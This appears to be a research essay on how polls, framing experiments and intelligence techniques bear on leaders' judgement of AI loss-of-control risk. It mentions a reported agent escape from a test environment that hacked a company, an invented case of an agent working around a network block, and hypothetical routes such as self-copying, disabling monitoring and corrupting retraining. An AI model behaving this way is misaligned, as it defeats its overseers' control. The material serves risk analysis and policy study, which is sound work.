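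This method ranks messages against each other but cannot show that any of them changed people's minds, because it had no control group and did not ask what people believed before or afterwards. A message that ranks last can still persuade people who read it alone. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's low ranking to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any link to their own lives. The test did not distinguish these explanations from one another, or from the simpler one that many respondents thought extinction unlikely.

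Describing a real incident may persuade people when abstract warnings do not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

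That account is plausible, but the comparison is weak. Engagious did not assign people at random to the two scripts. Between rounds, the news changed and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for instance by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. The summary does not give the number of participants or name a sponsor. More surprisingly, participants in the first round supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign could win support for regulation without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, and such support would be poor evidence of what people believe about the risk.

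It is reasonable to worry more after learning that AI agents have escaped from a test, but it is hard to know how much more. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using this habit, writing that vivid stories of present harm can draw attention to AI "regardless of how common they may be". That may be good advice for persuading the public, but a leader who followed the most vivid story would estimate risk no better than one who ignored it.

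The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a stronger design. Its researchers ran three randomised experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults. The control groups read no message, while the other participants had to keep a short message on the screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions about AI and policies to regulate it. The institute published the methods in May 2026 but collected the answers between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot. All the messages were about what AI is and how it can be biased, including the harm that biased data can do to minorities. The experiments therefore cannot show how people respond to warnings of catastrophe, let alone warnings about a race.

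The FrameWorks questionnaire also shows how hard it is to score the public's beliefs about AI for accuracy. It lists statements such as "AI does not need human input" and "AI can do everything it needs on its own" as misconceptions. Both were clearly wrong at the time and, taken literally, still are. But a respondent who had grown more concerned about systems acting without their operators might agree more with such statements, and would then appear more confused. Anyone measuring debiasing with such questions has to keep revising the correct answers as the technology changes.

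### What voters choose when the options change

Polls in 2026 found broad support for controlling AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute designed the questions itself and recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Most of the questions about policy made voters choose between two positions:

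| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. The institute found a similar pattern for local data centres, where it kept the wording of the ban identical. Among voters, 57% preferred a ban over allowing data centres with no rules on AI, but only 38% preferred it over allowing them with such rules. Changing the alternative thus moved support by 19 points, far more than any of the messages did in the 2018 experiment. Voters need not have changed their view of AI to answer differently, because the two questions offered different choices. If officials respond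 in the same way, the list of options in a briefing paper may affect their recommendation more than the paper's description of the risk.

The survey also asked voters whether they agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 84% did. That figure overstates what is known about their views on the risk itself. The statement combines a claim about danger with a demand for action, so a voter who cares about only one of them may still agree. People also tend to agree with statements put to them, which is one reason that forced choices give better evidence. Finally, the statement did not mention any advantage that the United States might give up, so voters could agree without weighing a trade-off.

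Opinion is more divided when pollsters mention international rivalry. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their objection to restraint by one side alone is reasonable on most of the models in the previous section.

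Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI. China was named by 36% of respondents and the United States by 12%, while a third were not sure. Researchers could check whether these beliefs are wrong, because comparing two countries' best systems is easier than estimating the probability of losing control of AI, even if the answer depends partly on the measure. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans were slightly more likely to rate China's AI research above average than their own country's. They proposed testing how accurate information about the two countries' capabilities would affect opinion. Such a test would suit debiasing well because it could correct an overestimate of the rival without mentioning catastrophe.

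### Alarm and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the largest recent study of attitudes to military AI, gives reason to doubt that alarm about AI will lead to the restraint that many people who warn about it hope for. The polling firm Ipsos carried out the survey for the study in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they agreed with four statements about the dangers of AI, covering unemployment, AI's growing control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

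People who saw more danger in AI were modestly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 of a point more support, after controlling for age, gender, education, attitudes to the use of force and several other views. A respondent at the top of the risk scale would therefore be about 0.6 of a point more supportive than one at the bottom, compared with 2.7 points for the same difference in perceived benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the relation was also positive for the fully autonomous defence system, the use that respondents in every country liked least.

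Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may also think that other states are developing it for war, and conclude that their own country needs it too. This would be a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other. Alternatively, people who rate the risks highly may regard AI as important, and so expect it to matter in war as well. The researchers cannot tell which explanation is right, because they surveyed each person once and did not vary what respondents read. A third possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to most of the things a survey asks about. This would fit the other unexpected result, that respondents with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI, again by 0.10 of a point. The researchers had expected these respondents to see less need for it.

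The survey therefore shows that worry about AI and opposition to military AI are different things, and that a researcher who measures only the first cannot assume the second. It does not show that frightening people makes them favour military AI. The worked example from the opening section, where racing had an expected loss of 18 and pacing 16, helps explain the difference. Suppose a campaign makes a leader 50% more worried about everything to do with AI, including what a rival would do with it. The expected losses become 27 and 24, and pacing is still better. A leader who had wrongly halved the chance of losing control would have started with 13 for racing and 14 for pacing. These would rise to 19.5 and 21, and that leader would still race. General alarm does not correct the underestimate. To correct it, a message has to change how a person weighs the danger from their own country's programme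 against the danger from the rival's.

This may be why the results from 2018 and 2026 seem to conflict. The arms-race message attributed the danger to competition between the two countries, whereas the statements in the nine-country survey did not specify whose AI would cause the harm. But the studies differ in many other ways, including their dates, countries and questions, so this is a guess.

### What remains untested, and what it could say about leaders

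None of these studies tests the claim that losing control of AI is a way of losing the race. The arms-race message comes closest, but it warned of war between the two countries and accidents with military systems, not of losing to the AI. A proper test would give two groups the same facts about loss of control but describe it as a defeat to only one of them. A third group would read those facts without any mention of a race, so that researchers could see whether the word "race" increases fear of the rival. Researchers would also have to ask separately about the risk from the home programme and the threat from abroad. Detecting a change as small as the fall from 49% to 46% in 2018 with reasonable reliability would take about 4,300 people in each group, and Zhang and Dafoe had about 500.

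Even a clear result would show how framing affects voters rather than leaders. Public opinion matters to leaders because it limits what they can do without losing votes at the next election or, in China's case, provoking discontent. That limit is fairly loose at present. American voters want safety standards, and many also want their country to lead, so a president could cite the polls to support either racing or pacing AI development. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, and that officials and organised interests tend to settle questions that voters do not rank highly. The limit may tighten, since 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

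But the limits on what leaders can do don't tell us how well they judge risk. Their intelligence reports, technical advisers and experience with the rival government could each make them respond more or less strongly than the public to the same message.

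## Experiments on how politicians and officials take in evidence

Experiments on people who hold office can show whether they respond to evidence as the public does. Few exist, because politicians are hard to recruit in large numbers. The participants were members of parliament, councillors, mayors and government staff, and they answered questions about matters such as school satisfaction surveys and tax letters. None was a president or security adviser. They are still closer to a national leader than an online panel of voters is, because they make public decisions and have to defend them.

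### The same choice described as a gain or a loss

If reframing works, it works by changing how a choice is described. The standard test of such effects is a problem devised by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky, retold in Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014). In the problem, a disease is about to kill 600 people, and the government can choose between two programmes.

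| | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Described as a gain | 200 people live | One chance in three that all 600 live, two in three that nobody does |
| Described as a loss | 400 people die | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do |

The two rows describe the same facts, and each programme leads to 400 deaths on average. Someone who prefers the first programme in one row should prefer it in the other. But people tend to choose the certain result when they read about lives saved, and to gamble when they read about deaths. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, this happens because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and will take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

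Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave a version of the problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, randomly assigning each to read about either gains or losses. Of those who read about gains, 41% chose the gamble, compared with 80% of those who read about losses. Among 1,557 citizens of the same countries, the figures were 36% and 71%, according to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The wording therefore changed the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points among politicians and 35 among citizens. Results for individual countries are much less certain. Only 29 Israeli members took part, and the 16-point shift among them could be chance.

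Other experiments also find that politicians are susceptible to framing, but their results differ on whether politicians are more susceptible than other people. Sheffer and Loewen, in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found the effect among 440 local politicians in the United States. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament, partly using choices with real rewards. The members' choices departed from expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability, in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people's do. *How politicians make decisions under risk* also found that politicians violated expected utility theory but looked more rational than students. *In a League of Their Own* found little evidence of a gap between Dutch local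 politicians and students.

The 39-point shift shows that wording can influence leaders, but on the outcome ladder it changed only their recommendations. The politicians' estimates did not change, because the disease problem states every probability. The shift also did not make their judgements more accurate. Both programmes have the same expected result, so neither choice is a mistake, and the only error is that the answer depends on the wording.

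Presenting loss of control as defeat could backfire, because talk of losses made politicians more willing to gamble. A leader who believes that the country will certainly lose its lead if it slows down, but might keep it by racing, faces a choice like the one in the second row of the table. Talk of defeat could then make racing more attractive. Describing what the country would keep by slowing down, such as control over its own systems, might encourage caution instead. This is a guess, since in practice both courses are gambles and nobody has run the test with AI. Linde and Vis also found that votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting the reference point from which their politicians measured gains and losses. A leader might therefore see a fall in the polls as the loss to avoid, even after a briefing on the danger to humanity.

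Sheffer and colleagues also studied whether politicians persist with a failing programme. They told 382 members of parliament that a government had put $500 million into business loans, expecting to recover all of it, and was either $50 million or $200 million short. The department wanted another $100 million, which it predicted would make up the shortfall and pay for itself. More politicians than citizens voted to continue (84% against 71%). Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to escalate a commitment after losing money.

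The details support a weaker conclusion. The department forecast that the extra $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million, so voting for it was reasonable. If past losses had driven the votes, support should have been higher when the shortfall was larger. Instead, 81% of politicians voted to continue in that case and 86% when the shortfall was small, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians may have trusted the department's forecast more than citizens did. That would matter for a national AI programme, where much of what a leader hears about the risks comes from the people who run it. The politicians were also more attached than citizens to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. A proposal to slow down may therefore start at a disadvantage once a government has begun to race.

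### Reading figures that contradict a position

To test whether politicians would recognise an inconvenient fact, researchers need questions with correct answers, which framing experiments don't have. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues wrote to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark and got answers from 954. They put similar questions to 1,006 Danish citizens. One question presented invented figures for two schools. At the first, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, and at the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The first school has more satisfied parents, but the second has the higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77% (the article gives 75%).

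Some councillors saw the labels "School A" and "School B". Others saw "public school" and "private school", which touches on a long-running dispute in Danish politics about who should provide public services. The researchers had already asked everyone's views on that dispute. A parallel experiment used road maintenance. With neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. With the political labels, 84% to 98% answered correctly if the figures fully suited their views, but only 38% to 61% if the figures went fully against them. The labels made a statistically clear difference in three of the four comparisons. Most councillors could do the sum with neutral labels, so a lack of numerical skill cannot explain why they did worse when the figures went against their views.

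Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people who want a particular conclusion examine the evidence in ways that lead to it. Baekgaard and colleagues consider two other explanations. Councillors may have drawn on what they already knew about public and private providers, which can be sensible, or they may have used the label as a short cut. The prior-knowledge explanation fits poorly with the instructions, which were to judge from the table alone. For someone preparing a briefing, the cause matters less than the fact that a correct table can leave many readers with the wrong answer.

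A third experiment, about rehabilitation after injuries, tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures, and every row favoured the same provider by about 83% to 75%. Baekgaard and colleagues expected the longer tables to overcome resistance. Instead, when the private provider was better, the gap between how well councillors who welcomed the result and those who did not could identify it grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five. Most of that growth came from improvement among councillors who liked the result, while the others changed little. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant. The extra evidence seems not to have helped the councillors who resisted the result. It may have overloaded them or given them more material to argue with.

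Another remedy is to make people justify their answers. In earlier research on students and other members of the public, this had often led to more careful reasoning. Researchers in Denmark tested it on 889 councillors in late 2014 and on 2,109 citizens two years later. Participants again had to compare two providers, this time of care for the elderly, with satisfaction rates of 83% and 75%. The researchers told some participants beforehand that they would have to write an argument they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other provider was better. The table shows the estimated share who answered correctly.

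| | Figures fully against their views | Figures fully for their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Citizens, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Citizens, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

The requirement made politicians more biased. It seems to have made citizens less so, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

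In a separate experiment, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to reveal figures about two schools. Those who had to justify their verdict spent 21% longer looking at the figures, an average of 29.3 seconds instead of 24.3. If participants in the first experiment behaved the same way, they put the extra effort into defending a conclusion, and laziness does not explain the failure.

Politicians may have got worse because they learn to treat changing their minds as a weakness, since voters and rivals punish inconsistency. The wording of the task is a less likely explanation. It asked participants what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent, but citizens had the same instructions and did not get worse. The requirement had no effect on councillors who had won their first election a year earlier, and all of the harm was among those who had served for at least five years. These experienced councillors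 tended to cite the figures that suited them, and more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when the figures did not. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative.

A leader who has publicly promised to win the AI race may be harder to persuade than one who has yet to take a position. If so, briefings would do most good early in a term. Having to defend recommendations in front of the group may not make wargame players reason better. Reminding politicians that voters are watching is no more dependable. In the disease problem, it had no clear effect on the members of parliament whom Sheffer and colleagues tested, and Sheffer and Loewen found that it made some American local politicians more willing to take risks.

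However, loss of control of AI is not yet a party dispute in most countries, as outsourcing has long been. The councillors also answered quickly, about imaginary providers, with nothing to lose by being wrong. Politicians might take more care over a real decision, or feel more pressure to reach the answer their supporters want.

### Revising an estimate

Leaders will have to weigh most information about AI risk against what they already believe, with no single correct way to read it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied how government officials, aid agency staff and researchers do this at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. At the main workshops, 162 of 526 eligible people completed the survey. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme, saw the results of a study, and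 then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the size of the effect in the study and the confidence interval around it, which indicates how precise the result is.

The comparison was with Bayesian updating, the method that probability theory prescribes. Under it,

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study. (This *k* has nothing to do with the one that measured how bad loss of control is.) Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 4 points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds a rise of 10. If the study's variance is also 4, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 7. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 12, *k* is one quarter and the new estimate should be only 5.5. An official who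 ignores precision might move to 6 both times, learning too little from the good study and too much from the poor one.

Participants were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals, and they changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases together could leave people expecting almost 10% more from a programme than a Bayesian would, with an uncertainty range 31% too narrow. The biases did not differ significantly between officials, aid staff and researchers, but officials began with higher expectations and more confidence than the other groups, despite knowing less about the programmes.

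Greater sensitivity to good news would be a serious problem if it extended to safety tests. The leader in the opening section starts with an estimate of 10%, which would fall to 6% after a reassuring result. An equally likely alarming result should raise it to 14%. If it would rise only to 12%, the average estimate after the test is 9%, so running the test can be expected to lower the estimate by one percentage point, whatever the truth about the system. A series of such tests would keep pushing the estimate down. But Vivalt and Coville measured hopes for aid programmes, and people may respond differently to news about dangers.

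The way results are presented to officials matters and is easy to change. In follow-up experiments, people paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Adding the range that contained the middle half of the probability also made them more responsive to the evidence. A red-team briefing could apply the first finding by reporting that a model deceived its testers in 12 of 400 trials, rather than giving a rate with an error margin. Vivalt and Coville also cite experiments in which discussion, statistics training, decision aids and summaries of several studies each had some success in improving how people updated their beliefs. Several of these experiments involved professional staff, whom voters do not punish for changing their minds. It may therefore be easier to correct a leader's advisers than the leader, though none of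 these studies compares the two directly.

Elected officials can update their beliefs reasonably well in some circumstances. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their municipality. They also had tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, on the researchers' assumptions. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the trial was large, though the trial's size apparently affected them less than it would a Bayesian. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

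Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their beliefs, or good news over bad, but the experiment was not precise enough to rule out either bias. It also measured beliefs only minutes after the officials saw the result. The findings may differ from those in Denmark because of the subject, since a mayor can learn that a nursery programme works less well than expected without conceding anything to a political opponent.

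### From a briefing to a policy

Only one of these experiments measured whether information led to a decision. In 2016 Hjort and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which was holding a convention for mayors. From 1,818 municipalities, they chose 881 at random and invited the mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters and explained that randomised trials had found they increased payment, and mayors left with a printed summary. The other 937 mayors were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality was sending such letters.

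About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were using the letters. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points, or roughly a third. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so if the invitation worked only through attendance, it raised adoption by about 4 points across all those invited. Adoption rose about as much among mayors who could not stand for re-election as among those who could. More than a year later, the mayors who attended and their tax officials still differed from the comparison group in their beliefs about the letters.

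This evidence is from the top rung of the outcome ladder, and it can be judged against an accuracy standard because independent trials had already shown that the policy worked. It is less clear which part of the session made the difference. Some mayors may have heard of reminder letters for the first time, though a third of the comparison municipalities already sent them. If the session had worked by drawing attention to unpaid taxes, mayors should also have adopted other measures, but it had no effect on whether they offered financial incentives for paying. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

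Reminder letters are also about as favourable a case as a researcher could choose. They cost little and bring in money. A mayor can order them without anyone else's consent, and the municipality can stop sending them if they fail. Their value does not depend on what the next town does. Slowing a national AI programme would immediately burden companies and agencies that can resist, to prevent an accident that might not have happened anyway. Its value depends heavily on how a rival responds, and no trial can show that it works. A leader who accepted everything in a briefing on loss of control could still reasonably refuse to slow down, whereas a mayor who believed the research on letters had little reason not to send them. The Brazilian result shows that information can change policy when the lack of it is the main obstacle, which may not be the case for AI.

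No experiment published since 2024 appears to have given officials or legislative staff information about AI risk and compared them with a group that did not receive it. Randomised wargames with security professionals come closest, but they record choices inside a game. Such experiments are difficult partly because there are so few leaders. Researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a policy from 45% to 55%, and the United States Congress has only 535 members. Sheffer and colleagues managed with 154 people because the effect they were looking for was about four times as large. Researchers studying AI risk would probably have to recruit legislative staff, civil servants or local politicians.

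## Tests of structured analytic techniques and bias training

Danish councillors misread a correct table when the figures went against their politics, and those who had to justify their answers did worse. Intelligence services use structured analytic techniques to prevent this kind of error. US and British agencies expanded their use after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 US law made the techniques compulsory in intelligence work, but about a third of the 80 analysts in a later survey at one US agency said they never used them. National leaders are unlikely to follow such procedures themselves, but the people who brief them might. Analysts are also easier to study than leaders, because there are more of them and researchers can set them problems with known answers.

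### Competing hypotheses, step by step

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, set out the analysis of competing hypotheses in its *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and play down the rest. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the relevant evidence, then rates in a matrix how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes items that do not help to tell the explanations apart and adds up the negative ratings for each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely. The analyst then checks whether that result depends on a few doubtful items, reports it, and names future events that would support or undermine it.

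In an invented case, an AI agent under test has contacted an outside server, although it should have been confined to an isolated network. Engineers may have left a connection open by mistake, and the agent may have used it like any other tool. A rival may have interfered from outside. Or the agent may have acted on its own, working around a block that its instructions told it to respect. Players in wargames about AI have found it hard to answer questions about what caused such incidents.

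| Evidence | Faulty set-up | Rival's interference | System acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's traffic reached an outside server | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| A firewall rule was missing | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| The access logs show no intruder | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| The agent tried several blocked addresses before it found an open one | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The traffic to the outside server is the most alarming item in the table, but all three explanations predict it, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. The matrix shows why an official would be wrong to treat the escape itself as proof of a rogue AI or a Chinese attack.

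After that the technique is less help, because two explanations tie. An analyst who considers the missing firewall rule highly inconsistent with the system acting on its own will change that −1 to −2 and blame the set-up. Another may consider the blocked addresses highly inconsistent with the set-up explanation and blame the system. The technique has no rule for deciding between −1 and −2. It also doesn't count positive ratings, so it makes no difference how strongly the blocked addresses point to the system.

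An analyst using probability theory would instead take each explanation in turn, estimate how likely each item of the same evidence would be if that explanation were true, and multiply those estimates together and by how likely the explanation was beforehand. Multiplying the estimates assumes that, under any one explanation, the items are independent of each other.

| | Faulty set-up | Rival's interference | System acting on its own |
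|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic reached an outside server | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Firewall rule missing | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| No intruder in the logs | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Blocked addresses tried first | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Product | 7.2% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Result if all three were equally likely beforehand | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Result if they were 70%, 10% and 20% likely beforehand | 67% | 5% | 29% |

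If the three explanations were equally likely before the evidence was considered, the system probably acted on its own. But if most earlier escapes had turned out to be configuration errors, the investigators should start from something like the last row, where a faulty set-up is still the best explanation. The analysis of competing hypotheses has no step to account for base rates, which are how often each kind of event happens.

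### Trials with intelligence analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive the usual half-day of training and then use the technique. The other half could work however they liked and had the training afterwards.

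The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that 5% of the population was Acanda, 20% Bango, 30% Conda and 45% Dengo. They also knew 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each was in every tribe. The method in the second table gave him a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

Nine of the 25 analysts who used the technique chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in four. Only three of those using the technique took account of the size of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. Dividing each tribe's probability by its share of the population shows that the 12 facts alone fitted the Acanda about as well as the Conda. The Conda were more probable because they were six times as numerous.

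The trial tested the technique as analysts apply it, which differs from the version in the manual. Only five of the 25 analysts who used it ignored the supporting evidence as instructed, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach was better because it wasted less information. The technique did have some effect on how people worked. Twenty of those who used it considered how well each item distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight in the other group. Fifteen checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one in the other group.

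The analysts then answered a questionnaire asking for the probability of each tribe. Those who had used the technique rated the usefulness of the 12 facts far more accurately than the others did, but their probabilities were no more accurate. They were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other group and 33 for random answers. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, and 50 people are too few to settle whether the technique does harm. But the results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2 points in the average error to an increase of 11.

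Defenders could object that real intelligence problems are nothing like this puzzle, but Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on tidy problems is unlikely to succeed on messy ones. That is reasonable for weighing evidence. However, the puzzle gave participants the four possible answers, so it could not show whether the technique helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. That may be the technique's main use for officials who have never seriously considered losing control of their own AI.

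Earlier trials had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that the technique reduced confirmation bias only among people without professional experience of analysis, partly because the experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants. A 2000 study from the US Joint Military Intelligence College found that structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another.

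A later British experiment used a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons to test the version of the technique that the Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. The technique did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes how much weight people give it. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on whether participants judged information credible. That could matter for AI, because officials have an obvious reason to suspect deception in reports about a rival but may not think to look for it in the behaviour of their own system. Taken together, the published experiments on the technique show little or no overall improvement in judgment, and possibly some harm.

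Many experiments on bias involve students, and analysts sometimes argue that their profession is different. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a book chapter that combines the results of many experiments, finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence work differently from other work. But it finds that the amount of information, reliance on memory and having to answer for a judgment probably change how the order of evidence affects people's judgments.

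### Adding up the parts of a risk

The analysts also made an error on the tribe questionnaire that matters for estimates of catastrophe. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among analysts who had used the technique and 154% among the others. When the same people gave only two probabilities, that the man was from a friendly tribe and that he was from a hostile one, the totals were close to 100%. People tend to assign more probability to an event when it is divided into parts. In two earlier experiments, students gave terrorist attacks a total probability 2.4 times as high when they forecast attacks by Al Qaeda and by others separately.

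The same thing could happen in a briefing on AI. An adviser might put the chance of loss of control at 6%, then separately give 4% to a system that copies itself to outside servers, 4% to one that disables its monitoring and 3% to one that corrupts its own retraining. If no two of these events can happen together, they add up to 11%, although the adviser has learned nothing new about AI. A wargame that takes players through several routes to disaster could raise their estimates in this way. A briefing that lists everything a rival might do could also raise their estimate of the risk from the rival, which they weigh against the risk from their own programme. The higher figure may still be the better one if the list included a danger the adviser had overlooked. To find out, the organisers would have to ask the adviser for both the overall estimate and its parts, and then to reconcile them.

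Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' estimates more than the technique did. Adjusting each person's four probabilities to total 100% cut the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 people cut it to 9, and averaging groups of three gave much of that benefit. Some of the improvement was mechanical, since averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not.

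Neither method would correct the discount. A leader's figures can add up to 100% and still be wrong. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If the right figure is 10% and three advisers say 4%, 5% and 6%, their average is 5%. Averaging would help more if the group included people whose jobs did not depend on the programme.

### Arguing against a plan

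The analysis of competing hypotheses helps analysts explain past events. The other common techniques are better suited to choosing between racing and pacing, because a leader making that choice has to judge what will happen.

In *devil's advocacy*, the leader assigns someone to build the best possible case against the view that most of the group holds. The group hears the case and answers it, and the leader then decides whether the original view needs to change. In an AI policy meeting, the advocate might argue that their own programme is a bigger danger than the rival's. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), cites academic studies in which devil's advocacy did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and in some cases made them more confident in the view it was meant to challenge.

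One possible reason is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. The group can treat the objections as a test to pass, then feel that answering them has justified its confidence. Something similar may have happened to the Danish councillors who had to prepare an argument against an opponent. A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss because they will still disagree after the meeting. A leader who wants to hear the case for pacing might therefore do better to invite someone who believes it than to ask an aide to argue it. However, the dissenter could be wrong and still persuade the leader.

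Another option is to have the people who hold a view argue against it themselves. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, people are naturally good at finding reasons for an explanation they favour, but can produce reasons against it when required to. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people how they would have responded if the evidence had pointed the other way. The question made participants less likely to dismiss evidence that contradicted their views.

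The question would be easy to use in a briefing on AI. Suppose a test finds no sign that a model can escape its restrictions, and this reassures the leader. An aide could ask what the leader would have thought of the same test if the model had escaped. A leader who would have called the test unrealistic should not find it reassuring now. The question works just as well on an adviser who accepts every alarming result and finds fault with every reassuring one, which gives it an advantage over techniques that push everyone in one direction.

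A *premortem* is designed to push judgement in one direction, towards seeing how a plan could fail. Before the plan goes ahead, the leader tells the team to imagine it has already failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, the team pools them, and the leader changes the plan to deal with the most serious. Because everyone has to explain the failure, nobody looks disloyal for mentioning a weakness.

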